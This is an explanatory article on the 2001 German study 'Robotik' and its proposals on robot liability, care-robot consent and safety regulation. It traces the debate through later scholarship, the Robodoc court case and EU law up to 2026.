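# The 2001 German study "Robotik" on law, liability and the regulation of robots

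## The study, its authors and the law of 2001

*Robotik. Perspektiven für menschliches Handeln in der zukünftigen Gesellschaft* ("Robotics: prospects for human action in the society of the future") is a German technology assessment from 2001. Eight authors from engineering, medicine, economics, philosophy and law wrote it for the Europäische Akademie, an institute in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler that studied the consequences of new technology. It covers the state of robotics, its use in medicine and the rules it might need, including who pays when a robot injures someone or breaks something. The European Parliament took up the same question in 2017, when it raised the idea of "electronic persons", robots that would be liable for the damage they cause.

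Springer published the book in November 2001 and reprinted it in 2014. In *Robotik*, Christaller, Decker, Gilsbach and colleagues (2001) divided their 280 pages into seven chapters:

1. Introduction
2. Rational technology assessment and robotics
3. Robotics: foundations, examples, visions
4. Robotics and human action
5. Legal aspects of robotics
6. Health-economic aspects of robotics and telematics (the use of telecommunications) in medicine
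7. Summary and recommendations for action

Two of the authors, Gerd Hirzinger and Gerhard Schweitzer, built robots, and Thomas Christaller worked on artificial intelligence. Joachim Gilsbach was a neurosurgeon, and Karl Lauterbach, who became Germany's health minister twenty years later, was a health economist. Dieter Sturma came from philosophy and Erich Schweighofer from law. Michael Decker, a physicist by training, worked on technology assessment at the academy. The German Aerospace Center, Hirzinger's employer, catalogues the book as Christaller, Decker and colleagues (2002), *Perspektiven für menschliches Handeln in der zukünftigen Gesellschaft*, so the same work is listed under two years.

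The eight authors' names are in alphabetical order, so Christaller's place at the front does not show that he led the group or wrote most of the text. References usually shorten the list to "Christaller et al.", which makes it easy to overrate his share. He was the group's specialist in artificial intelligence.

The chapter on law begins on page 135, and later authors cite it under the name of Schweighofer, an Austrian specialist in legal informatics, which covers both the use of computers in law and the law of computers. Schweighofer (2020) lists the whole book in his *Schriftenverzeichnis* (list of publications) as a joint work with Christaller and the others. Claims from the legal chapter are therefore best attributed to him, and the recommendations in chapter 7 to all eight authors. The same list includes *Auf dem Weg zur ePerson* ("On the way to the e-person"), a 2001 volume he co-edited.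 The title alone does not show that anyone in 2001 was proposing legal personality for robots, although it resembles the Parliament's later phrase.

In 2001 the academy also published a volume with the same title, *Robotik*, as number 29 of its Graue Reihe ("grey series"). This may be a separate printing of the summary and recommendations, but the library record has no table of contents to confirm this.

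### What the authors meant by a robot

Fifteen years later, Decker took two definitions of a robot from the study for a chapter in Gless and Seelmann (2016), *Intelligente Agenten und das Recht*, a collection on the law of "intelligent agents". The one on page 18 comes from a guideline of the VDI, the association of German engineers. It defines a robot as a freely reprogrammable manipulator with at least three independent axes, which moves material, parts or tools along variable programmed paths. This definition covers assembly-line arms but few other robots.

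The definition on page 19 is much wider. It defines robots as sensorimotor machines, which combine sensing with movement, and which extend what human beings can do. They consist of mechatronic components, sensors and computer-based control. They differ from other machines in their complexity, with more degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) and more varied and extensive behaviour. Under this definition, a robot need not look human, learn or think. There is no minimum number of degrees of freedom, so how many are enough remains a matter of judgment.

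Decker tried the definition on some ordinary machines. An automatic door opener and a bread-baking machine both have mechatronic parts, a sensor and a controller, but he judged them too simple to be robots. A modern aircraft or car has the same elements and is far more complex, so it would count as a robot, although hardly anyone calls it one. The first washing machines were high technology in their day but would now rank with the door opener. A current model measures the load, the dirt and the type of fabric, and uses them to work out the water, temperature and detergent. Decker put it at the level of a robot. These are his readings from 2016, not examples from page 19, but they show that because the definition requires a robot to be more complex than "other machines", the boundary moves as the other machines improve.

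The reference to human action matters as much as the complexity. For Decker, it is a reminder that a robot is a technical means to somebody's end, and that other means could serve the same end. One can take the rust off a balcony railing with a nail file, or mow a tiny front garden with a ride-on mower, but both tools are poorly suited to the job. Technology assessment, as he describes it, is this kind of judgment on a large scale, with legal, ethical, economic and social effects included. Nobody can therefore assess a robot without considering the setting in which people use it.

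A manufacturer can design a whole hall around its industrial robots, keep the public out and train the staff. Service robots, which work mainly outside industrial production, do not have such a controlled setting. Decker gives the example of a robot that cleans a railway station. The operator can choose a floor that suits the robot, as long as travellers do not slip on it, but cannot remove the platform edges, stairs or moving passengers. The robot might also hurt these passengers, who have had no training with it.

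Christaller did not think that robots were close to acting independently. He gave a lecture in July 2002 that appeared in *Die Zukunft des Menschen* (2002), published by a different academy, the Akademie für Technikfolgenabschätzung in Baden-Württemberg. He did not define machine autonomy in the lecture. He said that Honda's humanoid Asimo could walk and slowly climb stairs, but that people seemed to be steering it remotely at many demonstrations. He called trying to create intelligence purely in software a dead end, and said that work on giving it a robot body was at the very beginning. In *Robotik*, a handbook chapter from around 2000, he, Burgard and Knoll were a little more hopeful. They noted that many people regarded fully autonomous humanoids as science fiction, but they expected humanoids, or parts of them, to enter daily life as personal robots before very long.

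### Liability law in 2001

When the study appeared, neither Germany nor Austria had a liability rule specifically for robots. In *Ethical Regulations on Robotics in Europe*, Nagenborg, Capurro and colleagues (2008) still found only a few ethical regulations that dealt explicitly with robots, but a vast number that might apply to them. Their subject was wider than liability, but a lawyer with a damages claim had much the same problem of working out which general rule fitted the machine.

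A duty to pay can come from a contract or from tort, the law of wrongs that applies even between people who have no agreement with each other. Hanisch (2012) divided liability for robots this way in the talk *Haftungskonzepte für Roboter*, with a residual class for everything else. A hospital that buys a faulty robot can turn to the seller under the contract of sale. A traveller whom the cleaning robot knocks over has no contract with the company that built it, so tort is the law that matters for bystanders.

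The basic rule of tort is fault liability. Under section 823 of the German Civil Code, anyone who intentionally or negligently injures another person's body, health or property must compensate them for the harm. Negligence means failing to take the care that the situation requires. The victim has to prove the injury, its cause and the fault. Gless and Seelmann remark that this raises few problems when one person answers for a single act of their own, but more when several people divide the work. With robots, the work is nearly always divided. The traveller would have to show, for example, that the cleaning company skipped its maintenance or that a programmer overlooked an obvious danger, and the evidence would be in the other side's files. Since 1968, German courts had eased this problem for claims against manufacturers by reversing the burden of proof, so that the manufacturer had to show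 it was not at fault.

Strict liability does not require fault. The German term is *Gefährdungshaftung*, roughly "liability for creating a danger", and the justification is that a person who runs something dangerous for their own benefit should bear the cost of the accidents, including those that no amount of care would have prevented. The victim still has to prove the harm and its connection with the danger. In Germany this kind of liability exists only where a statute creates it, and the courts have refused to extend the statutes to similar cases. Austrian courts have been more willing to do so for operations of comparable danger, so the same robot accident could be decided differently in the two countries.

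Cars are the best-known case. Under section 7 of the German Road Traffic Act, the keeper (*Halter*) must pay if the operation of the car injures a person or damages property. The keeper is the person who holds the car and uses it for their own purposes, whether or not they own it or were driving. In 2001 a keeper could avoid liability by proving that the accident was unavoidable, unless a defect in the car or a failure of its mechanisms caused it. A keeper whose brakes failed in a way that no inspection could have predicted still had to pay, up to a statutory limit, and insurance was compulsory.

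The Act defined a motor vehicle as any land vehicle that moves by engine power and does not run on rails, which could include a mobile robot. Section 8, however, exempted vehicles that could not go faster than 20 kilometres an hour on level ground, so strict liability did not apply to a cleaning robot at walking pace. Being a "robot" in the study's sense therefore had no legal consequence, since a car and an advanced washing machine could both meet the definition on page 19, but only the car had a keeper who was strictly liable.

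The rules for animals offer a closer comparison in one respect, because an animal moves by itself and can surprise its keeper. Under section 833 of the German Civil Code, the keeper of a pet was strictly liable for the harm it did, but the keeper of a domestic animal that served their work or livelihood, such as a farmer's cow, could avoid liability by proving proper supervision. Austrian law let any keeper avoid liability that way. Anyone who wanted to model robot liability on animals would have to specify which rule they meant. The German rule would have an odd result, because the keeper of a household robot would face stricter liability than the keeper of a commercial one.

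The underlying problem is very old. In Gless and Seelmann's volume, the legal historian Cosima Möller discusses a Roman case in which a mule injures another man's slave. If someone was driving the mule, liability was based on the driver's conduct. If the mule acted of its own accord, the lawyer had to rely instead on the fault of someone who took on an animal they could not control, on strict liability, or on a stricter duty of care.

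The rules on keepers applied to the person who had the thing, while the maker came under the Product Liability Directive (85/374/EEC). The European Community adopted the directive in 1985, and Germany and Austria had turned it into national law by 1990. It made the producer liable for damage from a defective product without proof of carelessness. "Producer" included the maker of a component, a firm that put its own brand on the product, and the importer who brought it into the Community. A product was defective if it did not offer the safety that people may reasonably expect, given its presentation, its foreseeable use and when the producer put it into circulation. A better model released later did not make the older one defective.

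Under Article 4, the victim had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The victim did not have to prove fault, but the remaining burden was still heavy when the product was a complicated machine. It was easy to show that a robot arm had struck someone. An expert had to determine whether the cause was a defect, a careless user or an unlucky movement within the normal range, and the victim lost if the expert could not tell. The Directive defined products as movable things and did not mention software, so lawyers also argued over whether a program was a product. This mattered less where the producer sold the program inside the robot, since the robot as a whole was certainly a movable thing.

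A producer could avoid liability even when a defect was proven. Under Article 7(e), the development risk defence applied if scientific and technical knowledge at the time the producer put the product into circulation did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The European Court of Justice read this narrowly in 1997, holding that the test was the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the particular producer knew or what was usual in its industry. Member states could drop the defence, though few did. For a new kind of machine, the defence still left a gap, because the victim bore the loss from a danger that nobody could yet have detected, unless another rule helped. The producer could also avoid liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after the product left its hands.

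The Directive covered damage to property only if the item was of a kind that people normally use privately and the victim had mainly used it that way. It did not cover damage to the defective product itself. It also set a threshold of 500 euros (500 ECU in the original text, the unit that the euro replaced one for one in 1999), which Germany treated as a deductible. If a defective robot ruined a private computer worth 2,000 euros, the producer owed 1,500 euros, and if it broke a vase worth 400 euros, the producer owed nothing under the Directive. The owner of the vase could still sue for fault, but had to prove what that claim required. A factory whose machines the same robot had wrecked had to rely on such a claim for its whole loss.

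## Who pays when a robot causes harm

The study's most definite proposal on liability is that the keeper of a robot that can learn should have to prove they were not at fault if it harms somebody. Nagenborg and colleagues cite Schweighofer's chapter on law for this proposal (page 149). According to their citations of the same chapter, Schweighofer also doubted that the liability of animal keepers could serve as a model for robots (page 144), wanted robots to give people enough information to foresee what the machines will do (page 145), and thought that ordinary citizens could not understand such complex machines (page 147).

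These page numbers may not all be correct. The web version of the paper also cites page 144 for a 2006 German constitutional court ruling on shooting down aircraft. The book came out five years before that ruling, so at least one reference to that page is wrong.

In the same passages, Nagenborg and colleagues included several ideas of their own, which a reader could easily mistake for the study's. They suggested that a keeper who follows the operating instructions may count as innocent, that the law on dogs is worth re-examining, and that a group of experts should investigate accidents.

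### A robot in a railway station

Decker's station-cleaning robot shows what the proposal would change. Suppose a cleaning company runs the robot and is therefore its keeper. To avoid paying specialists to load the floor plan, the timetable and travellers' usual routes, the company bought a robot that draws its own map and learns the routes. In Gless and Seelmann, Decker doubts that paying specialists is affordable for most service robots, because their surroundings keep changing and the specialists would have to come back. One evening the robot turns at the foot of a staircase and knocks a traveller down. Her medical bills and lost earnings come to 20,000 euros, and her broken phone was worth 400 euros.

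The table shows her position under German law as it stood in 2001, under the rules for animals if a court could apply them to robots, and under the study's proposal.

| Rule | Whom she sues | What she must prove | How the defendant can escape | What she gets if she wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | The company | The harm, its cause and the company's carelessness | No proof needed; she loses if carelessness remains unproven | 20,400 euros |
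| 1985 directive | The manufacturer | The harm, a defect and the link between them | For example, by showing that the defect probably arose after delivery | 20,000 euros |
| Animal keeper, pet | The company | The harm, and that the robot's own behaviour caused it | Careful supervision is no excuse | 20,400 euros |
| Animal keeper, working animal | The company | The same | By proving proper supervision | 20,400 euros |
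| Reversed burden of proof | The company | The harm, and that a learning robot caused it | By proving that it was not at fault | 20,400 euros |

Each sum would be lower if the traveller was partly to blame, for instance because she ignored a warning signal. Schweighofer's points about foreseeable behaviour are relevant here, because it is hard to blame people for misjudging a machine they cannot understand. Nagenborg and colleagues would also educate the public about robots. Dreier and Spiecker genannt Döhmann (2012), in *Legal aspects of service robotics*, are less confident that information will help, because people cannot process much of it in the short time available. They also warn that making a robot easier to understand may make it less adaptable.

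Her claim for carelessness would probably fail. Dreier and Spiecker genannt Döhmann point out that an earlier breach of a duty of care can be enough, so she does not have to show that the company did something wrong at the moment of the collision. For example, the company might have ignored complaints that the robot came too close to people. But the traveller cannot see the company's records, and even an expert may not be able to help her. Decker compares two robot hands. The first follows if-then rules written by a programmer, so an expert can read in the code that it closed because the sensors in the thumb and index finger both detected contact. The second learned with a neural network, so the expert finds only weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and cannot tell from them why it closed. An expert would have the same difficulty explaining the cleaning robot's turn.

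To claim against the manufacturer, the traveller must prove a defect rather than carelessness, but the robot learned its route after it left the factory. The manufacturer would argue that the robot was safe when delivered. She would answer that a robot that can learn to run into people was unsafe from the start. She could cite an example from Decker's chapter, in which children in a Japanese shopping centre blocked, pushed and kicked a robot that gave customers information. If such a robot learned to do its job by trial and error, it might learn to push the children back. Nobody would have programmed this, but a manufacturer could foresee it and rule it out. The directive does not settle the argument, and the claim for the phone would fail anyway because it is below the 500-euro threshold.

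### Robots, cows and dogs

An animal-keeper rule would spare her both problems, but how much it helped would depend on which animal the robot was compared to. The robot serves a business, so its closest match is a farmer's cow. In Austria the cow's keeper, like any animal keeper, already bears the burden of proof, which is very close to what Schweighofer proposed five pages later. His doubt about the animal model was therefore probably not an objection to placing that burden on keepers.

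Nagenborg and colleagues do not report his reasons. One plausible reason is that a robot, unlike a dog, has a manufacturer, who decided how it learns and may have sold a thousand others that learn in the same way. People also know roughly what a frightened dog might do but have no such experience with cleaning robots.

Nagenborg and colleagues respond to his doubt by pointing out that national rules on dogs have become much more detailed. They are interested in accidents without contact. As they describe German law, a keeper who fails to supervise a dog is also responsible when it startles road users and causes an accident. By analogy, a careless cleaning company would have to pay if the traveller fell down the stairs while dodging the robot. This is a good argument about which accidents a robot rule should cover, but it does little to solve the problem of proof. Detailed dog rules, such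 as a duty to use a leash, mostly govern how the keeper behaves. Similar rules for robots, such as a maximum speed and permitted hours, would make it easier to show that a company had broken them, but would also give a company that had followed them a better defence.

Lawyers still make the comparison. *Außervertragliche Haftung für fremde Autonomie* ("Non-contractual liability for the autonomy of others", Mayrhofer 2023) compares liability for human, animal and technical agents, with particular attention to the risk that victims cannot enforce their claims.

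### Where the reversed burden fails

Under the study's rule, the traveller has to show that the robot knocked her down, and the company then has to show that it was not to blame. If the maintenance log has a gap, or if nobody checked what the robot was learning, the company will probably fail and owe her 20,400 euros. This is reasonable, because only the company could have kept the records. Hanisch gives similar reasons for making the operator, here the cleaning company, the first to pay. The operator knows exactly how it uses the robot, handles the training and has access to the robot's memory. The rule also gives the victim one clear party to turn to.

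It is harder to see why the rule should apply only to robots that learn. A robot on a fixed route could knock the traveller down at the same staircase, and she would again have to prove carelessness from records she cannot see. The best argument for the restriction is that a learning robot's behaviour depends partly on where and how the keeper uses it. But the restriction would require courts to decide what counts as learning, and they could classify a robot that only updates its map either way.

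The traveller gets nothing under this rule if the company can show that it was careful, for example that it followed the instructions, serviced the robot on time and received no complaints. Nagenborg and colleagues write that the producer would then need to be held responsible, but in 2001 no rule guaranteed this. The traveller would have to bring a new claim against the manufacturer and prove a defect. If the experts could not find one, she would bear the whole 20,400 euros herself. If they did, she would recover 20,000 euros under the directive, and the other 400 only if the manufacturer could not prove that it was not at fault under the German case law on producers.

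A legislator could close this gap by making the manufacturer liable whenever the keeper has followed the instructions. But the manufacturer writes the instructions, and it would have a reason to make them so strict that hardly any keeper could comply, for example by demanding hourly checks or forbidding use near people. The Machinery Directive of 2006, which Nagenborg and colleagues discuss, offers some protection against this because designers must also allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse.

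Another solution is to change what the company has to prove. In an example from Hanisch, a cleaning robot injures an airport passenger because a sensor fails, although the maintenance is up to date. Under the study's rule, the company would not be liable because it was careful. Hanisch proposes a special robot liability under which the operator must show that the hardware and software worked properly and that nobody made a mistake in running the robot. The company could not show this because the sensor failed, so it would have to compensate the passenger. It could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, a supplier or the maintenance firm.

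This liability has limits. The victim must prove the harm and that the robot caused it. She may also have to prove that the robot failed, though it may be enough that such accidents typically result from a failure. Hanisch also requires the harm to have been foreseeable, and compares the robot with a human as a check. If the traveller had jumped off the stairs and a careful human cleaner would have hit her too, the company would presumably owe nothing.

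### The black box

With better evidence, fewer accidents would go unexplained. Nagenborg and colleagues suggest putting a "black box" in each robot, like the flight recorder in an aircraft. After an accident, an institution set up with the help of developers and producers would examine it. They present both ideas as their own, but Decker, a co-author of the 2001 study, credits the recorder to that study and to a 2013 guide from the German economics ministry. He gives no page number, but the idea of the recorder may well go back to 2001. The proposal for an institution appears only in Nagenborg and colleagues' paper. They want it above all for cases in which a robot got out of control although its user had behaved properly, where the reversed burden of proof does not help the victim.

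According to Decker, a recorder would at least let experts trace which weights had changed and what the robot had done. The record might show that the cleaning robot had passed close to the staircase every evening for three weeks, which the company should have noticed, or that a distance sensor had registered nothing, which would point to a defect. It might also contain a long list of changed weights that doesn't explain why the robot acted as it did.

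The traveller would also need access to the recording. Hanisch leaves open whether a victim has a right to see the robot's error memory and training records, while the operator can use both in its defence. An investigating body could solve this by examining the recorder for both sides. But if manufacturers ran the body, they would be investigating their own products, and courts and victims would have little reason to trust its findings unless it had independent members.

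### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a problem that better evidence cannot solve. He held that people can justly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. If a machine keeps learning in use, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can do this, even in principle. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ways of assigning responsibility cannot close.

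Suppose the recorder in the station works perfectly and shows that the robot had learned from thousands of travellers that people step aside, but that this traveller did not. Suppose also that the company had supervised the robot properly and the manufacturer had used the best methods of the time. If so, nobody was at fault, and the reversed burden of proof only helps the company to prove it.

Nagenborg and colleagues do not mention Matthias in their discussion of responsibility, but they reject his conclusion. They find it unacceptable in principle for developers and producers to bear no responsibility, and they point to the codes of ethics in which engineers and computing professionals accept it. In their view, the difficulty of attributing responsibility is no reason to stop trying to attribute it. This does not fully answer Matthias, who claims that the basis for blame is missing, not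 just hard to find.

Decker has a better reply, although he does not direct it at Matthias. People choose whether a robot may act at once on what it has learned. It could instead learn in the background, and someone could check the new behaviour at the next service before the robot uses it. The ordinary technicians could not do this alone, because people who know the station would have to judge whether the behaviour was acceptable, and specialists would have to make sure that the robot had not forgotten anything it needed. Unchecked learning would be acceptable only where surprises do no harm, as when a museum robot varies its tour. If the company or the manufacturer let the robot try out new behaviour among travellers, any resulting harm could be traced to a human decision. Decker concedes that waiting for a check sounds absurd to researchers in machine learning, because it sacrifices the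 quick adaptation that makes learning useful.

Moving the blame back to an earlier decision is risky. Hanisch warns that if merely using a robot counts as fault, the result is liability without fault and without its usual limits. It would be more honest to say that the keeper pays without being to blame, as a car keeper does when the brakes fail unforeseeably. Matthias's argument against blame is strong, but it is much weaker against a rule that only decides who bears a cost.

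Even so, the gap can have legal effects where liability depends on control. According to the editors' summary of Ruth Janal's chapter in Gless and Seelmann, French law would be more willing than the law of neighbouring countries to release an operator from liability if the operator could not control the robot because of its autonomy. The legal scholar Gunther Teubner has used the gap to argue for giving software agents partial legal capacity. Auer (2019), in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* ("Software agents with legal capacity"), considers this neither necessary nor suitable.

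### Strict liability and insurance

Under strict liability for keepers, the traveller would receive her 20,400 euros whether or not anyone could explain the accident. Hanisch accepts that such liability is the usual condition for permitting a new technology, but he hesitates to class robots as a danger. The normal test is whether the harm came from the particular danger the statute covers. He finds that this test does not work for robots, so the liability would have hardly any limit. In *Service robotics*, Decker, Dillmann and colleagues (2011) also ask whether running a service robot is a generally dangerous activity, like nuclear power or genetic engineering. They fear that very strict rules would make development unprofitable, although lax rules would increase public distrust if the robots often failed.

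Dreier and Spiecker genannt Döhmann expect most service robots, such as a cleaning robot moving at walking pace, to cause comparatively little damage, and they expect both the harm and its likely victims to be mostly foreseeable. This weakens the case for strict liability if its purpose is to control great dangers, such as those of a nuclear plant. It also means that strict liability would cost less, since insurers can price small, predictable accidents fairly easily. In networked robots, however, an error in one component could spread through the system and cause very large losses, and larger and less predictable losses are harder to insure. Dreier and Spiecker genannt Döhmann therefore want compensation schemes that distinguish between robots by their potential for damage and by how far they form part of a larger system.

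In 2016, Herbert Zech saw no need for a new strict liability for robots other than self-driving vehicles. According to the summary of his chapter in Gless and Seelmann, he wanted lawmakers to clarify fault liability first, and in particular to decide whether anyone may use autonomous robots outside protected spaces. If lawmakers prohibited this, the company would be at fault simply for running its robot in the station, which is not a protected space, and the traveller would not need to know why the robot had turned.

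Zech offered lawmakers three ways to redistribute the risk if they wanted robots everywhere in the long run. Under strict liability for manufacturers, the maker of the cleaning robot would pay the traveller and could add the expected cost of accidents to the price. Under strict liability for users with compulsory insurance, the cleaning company's insurer would pay. If accident insurance replaced liability, the traveller would claim from the insurance without suing anyone. This would probably be the quickest for her, although a scheme modelled on German workplace accident insurance would generally leave her to pay for the phone. The company would also have less reason to keep its robot away from the stairs, unless its premiums went up after an accident.

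## Medical and service robots, standards and research funding

The study also recommended ways to prevent harm. According to Nagenborg and colleagues, it called on page 164 for a new approach to protecting employees who work with robots, because the safety institutions' existing rules were impractical or unnecessary. Those rules kept people away from the robot unless special protective measures were in place, which was impossible in some jobs.

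### Robots without fences

Around 2001, an industrial robot usually stood inside a fence, and opening the gate stopped it. A technician who went in to teach it a new movement had to hold down a switch while the arm moved at no more than 25 centimetres a second. Because people stayed outside the fence during normal operation, there was no need to work out how badly a collision would hurt someone.

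This does not work when the job brings people close to the robot. A railway station cannot be fenced off for Decker's cleaning robot, and a robot that helps a patient out of bed has to touch the patient. Factories also had a reason to remove the fence. *From robots to robot assistants* (2001), a Fraunhofer conference paper, argued that many manual jobs demand more perception, dexterity and judgment than a robot can provide at a reasonable cost. These jobs also include simpler steps, which a robot could take over if it worked safely beside a person.

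Without a fence, designers have to make contact harmless or stop the robot in time. Cihak's *Robotik in der Medizin*, a 2004/05 student paper from the Technical University of Munich, describes how engineers did this for surgical robots, many of which began as industrial arms. They kept the arm slow, built in pauses so that the surgeon could intervene, and added sensors to limit the force on the patient. They could also define zones, such as the patient's head, where the arm moved very slowly or not at all. In one system, CASPAR, the robot switched off if the surgeon released a button. Halving a robot's speed reduces the energy of a collision to a quarter, but the work takes longer, and duplicate sensors make the robot considerably more expensive.

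When the study appeared, Directive 98/37/EC set the European safety requirements for machines. Directive 2006/42/EC, the Machinery Directive, replaced it at the end of 2009. Nagenborg and colleagues found that the new directive took much the same approach to contact between people and machines as the old one, and they asked whether it suited mixed teams of humans and machines. However, the 2006 text requires designers to prevent only contact that could lead to accidents, and to add guards or other protective devices where a risk remains. A robot too slow and weak to injure anyone may therefore touch people.

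The directive does not specify how slow or how weak that is, and detailed figures took a long time to appear. In 2016 the standards organisation ISO published a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, with limits on force and pressure for 29 points on the body. The study was right that the usual practice did not suit close cooperation, but the safety institutions' rules and the lack of standards seem to have been more of an obstacle than European law.

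The Machinery Directive also requires operating instructions, which must take account of the general education of non-professional users. The instructions help the cleaning company's staff, whom their employer must train anyway, but a traveller in the station will never see the instructions.

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Designers must adapt the protection against dangerous contact and psychological stress to whether people only share a space with a machine or interact with it. Where relevant, the machine must also signal what it is about to do to the people who run or maintain it. Schweighofer had similarly asked for foreseeable behaviour, which would help bystanders as well. Machines that learn must stay within a defined task and area of movement, and their safety systems must record data on safety-related decisions. The manufacturer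 must ensure these data remain available for a year so that the authorities can check the machine, but the regulation gives an injured traveller no right to see them.

### Care robots and the right to refuse

Krings, Böhle and colleagues (2012) count sixteen recommendations in the 2001 study and quote two at length in *ITA-Monitoring „Serviceroboter in Pflegearrangements“*, a report on service robots in care from a project that Decker led. One of the two, on page 221, deals with care technology such as computer-controlled ventilators, devices for moving a patient to another bed, and robots that help old or disabled people live independently. The study recommended using such robots only as tools that assist with care or help people manage at home. Humans should remain responsible for care, and people who need care should not be turned into objects by replacing the staff around them with robots.

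This recommendation is hard to enforce, because the same machine can support nurses or replace them. If a lifting device saves a nurse half an hour a day, the nursing home can give her more time to talk to residents, or it can cut staff. The choice depends on budgets and staffing rules, and the recommendation does not specify who should supervise them. Nagenborg and colleagues suggest that replacing human nurses may need special justification under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, since contact with nurses can be one of the last chances an old or ill person has to talk to anyone. The European Parliament took up the same concern in 2017. The German Ethics Council's *Robotics for Good Care* cites Austria's Bioethics Commission, which in 2018 called for data protection and for robots that are easy to adapt to changing needs.

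"Robotik" recommends on page 220 that when a robot has some freedom to make its own decisions, the people affected should be told this and must agree, explicitly or tacitly. In medical treatment and care, a refusal should work as a veto. The study argues that people must continue to set the goals and that nobody may use them merely as instruments. It adds that people can take responsibility for a robot only if they can understand, predict and influence it.

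Krings and colleagues note the objection that some patients are mentally unable to use a veto. For medical treatment, German law lets an authorised representative decide for them. The solution is less clear for a robot that serves a whole ward. If one of two patients in a room refuses it, the other may also lose the robot's help. Krings and colleagues also point out that, under the study's broad definition, a flat with built-in sensors, motors and control software can count as a robot system. A tenant can send a mobile robot out of the room, but vetoing the flat would mean switching off its equipment or moving out.

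Medical-device law did not cover all these machines. In 2001, Directive 93/42/EEC required manufacturers to show that a medical device met safety and performance requirements before selling it with a CE mark. Whether a machine was a medical device depended on its intended purpose, such as treating an illness or compensating for a disability. Nagenborg and colleagues cite Baxter and others, who feared that companies would avoid the expensive medical standards by selling machines developed for other purposes. A robot that fetches drinks is useful to healthy people too, so its maker could say it was not a medical device, even if it was badly suited to frail users. The EU's Medical Device Regulation replaced the directive in May 2021, but its scope still depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose.

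### The Robodoc case

Robodoc, a surgical robot that milled a channel in the thigh bone for a hip prosthesis, was no longer new when the study appeared. Fraunhofer IPA's *Präzisionsrobotik in der Wirbelsäulenchirurgie* (2001), an invitation to a press briefing that March, mentions that an accident hospital in Frankfurt had used it since 1994.

The legal dispute began with an operation in September 1995. According to *VI ZR 323/04* (2006), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), the operation took five and a half hours. The prosthesis fitted exactly, but the patient suffered nerve damage that impaired the use of her leg and foot. She sued the hospital, its medical director and the surgeon for damages, claiming that they had treated her wrongly and had not informed her properly. The case number dates from 1998, so her claim was already before the courts when the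 study came out. Two courts in Frankfurt rejected the claim, and the Federal Court dismissed her final appeal on 13 June 2006, nearly five years after the study.

The court found no error in the treatment. Doctors may use a new method if they have responsibly compared its likely advantages and its known or suspected disadvantages with the standard treatment, and if the comparison justifies the new method for the patient. The length of the operation did not prove a mistake either, because setting up Robodoc and taking its measurements took time, and the surgeon also had to rebuild part of the hip socket and expose the sciatic nerve. An expert told the lower court that a surgeon cannot always avoid overstretching this nerve in such a narrow space.

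The patient was partly right that her doctors had not told her enough. They had explained both the manual and the robotic method and said that the robotic one was new, but nobody had warned her that it might carry unknown risks. The Bundesgerichtshof held that doctors must clearly give this warning when a method is new, so that the patient can choose between a familiar danger and an uncertain one. With a standard treatment, they need not say that unknown complications are always possible, because this would only confuse and worry people. Doctors had first tested Robodoc on patients in the United States in 1992, only three years before this operation.

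The patient still lost, because the doctors had warned her about the injury she suffered. One doctor had explained which nerves the operation could damage and how this might affect her legs, and another had repeated the warning two days before the operation. The explanation concerned the conventional operation, but the court considered it sufficient. She had accepted the risk of nerve damage, so she could not claim compensation for it on the ground that nobody had mentioned other, unknown risks.

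This is less convincing if the robot made the nerve damage more likely, since a patient might accept a 1% risk but refuse a 5% risk. The patient in this case argued that the longer operation had increased the danger, and a 2003 study did find more nerve injuries with Robodoc than with manual surgery. But no representative comparison existed in 1995. The court said that doctors using a new method may have to tell patients about suspected risks if the suspicions are concrete enough, but not about mere conjecture. It did not decide whether her doctors should have warned her about the length of the operation.

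The court's rule and the study's recommendation would protect different patients. The court requires a special warning when a method is new, while the study recommended obtaining consent when a robot makes its own decisions. Robodoc cut along a path that the surgeon had planned, so the recommendation on page 220 might not have applied to it. The recommendation would always apply to a far more autonomous robot, but hospitals could drop the court's special warning once the method was well established.

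Official approval of a device does not remove the duty to warn. *Haftung bei Neulandmethode* (2022), an article on liability for new treatments, discusses a later decision by the same division of the court about a plastic spinal-disc prosthesis. The court treated the operation as a new method and held that a CE mark does not prevent a method from counting as new. The same reasoning would apply to a newly approved surgical robot.

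### Standards and research funding

Neither Krings and colleagues nor Nagenborg and colleagues report what the study recommended on technical standards and research funding, or in its chapter on health economics. Whom those recommendations were addressed to, and the reasons for them, are therefore unconfirmed.

A few years after the study, Cihak wrote that there were still no guidelines on how safe a medical robot had to be. Companies hesitated to develop such robots while the safety requirements and their liability were unclear. He considered a rule that a robot must be safer than a surgeon, but figures on surgeons' complications were often hard to get, and there were none for new robots. A lack of data was also a problem for the Robodoc patient, since the study that supported her argument appeared eight years after her operation. ISO published a safety standard for personal care robots,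 ISO 13482, in 2014.

Krings and colleagues proposed that Germany's federal research ministry, which had paid for their report, fund projects on the needs and fears of people who receive care, the future of care work and the public debate about robots. They also proposed studying social innovations alongside technical ones, because earlier research had mostly started with what robots could do and then asked how people could be brought to accept them. In 2007, more than two thirds of the 2.25 million people in Germany who needed care received it at home from relatives or visiting services, so flexible working hours or better housing might help many of them as much as a robot would.

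### Safety rules in late 2026

As of December 2026, cleaning robots are still subject to the 2006 Machinery Directive, which the Machinery Regulation will replace in January 2027. Surgical robots come under the Medical Device Regulation and must also meet the machinery requirements where these are more specific.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems. Providers must manage the risks, check the quality of training data, keep records and ensure that people can oversee and stop the system. An AI system is high-risk if, for example, it serves as a safety component in a product that needs an independent safety check. Software that stops a robot arm when it detects a person could be such a component.

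A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI built into products under the safety laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I. The original Act put medical devices in that section, so this date covers most surgical robots that use AI. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as biometrics and employment. The list includes emotion recognition, so a care robot designed to detect a resident's emotions could come under the earlier date.

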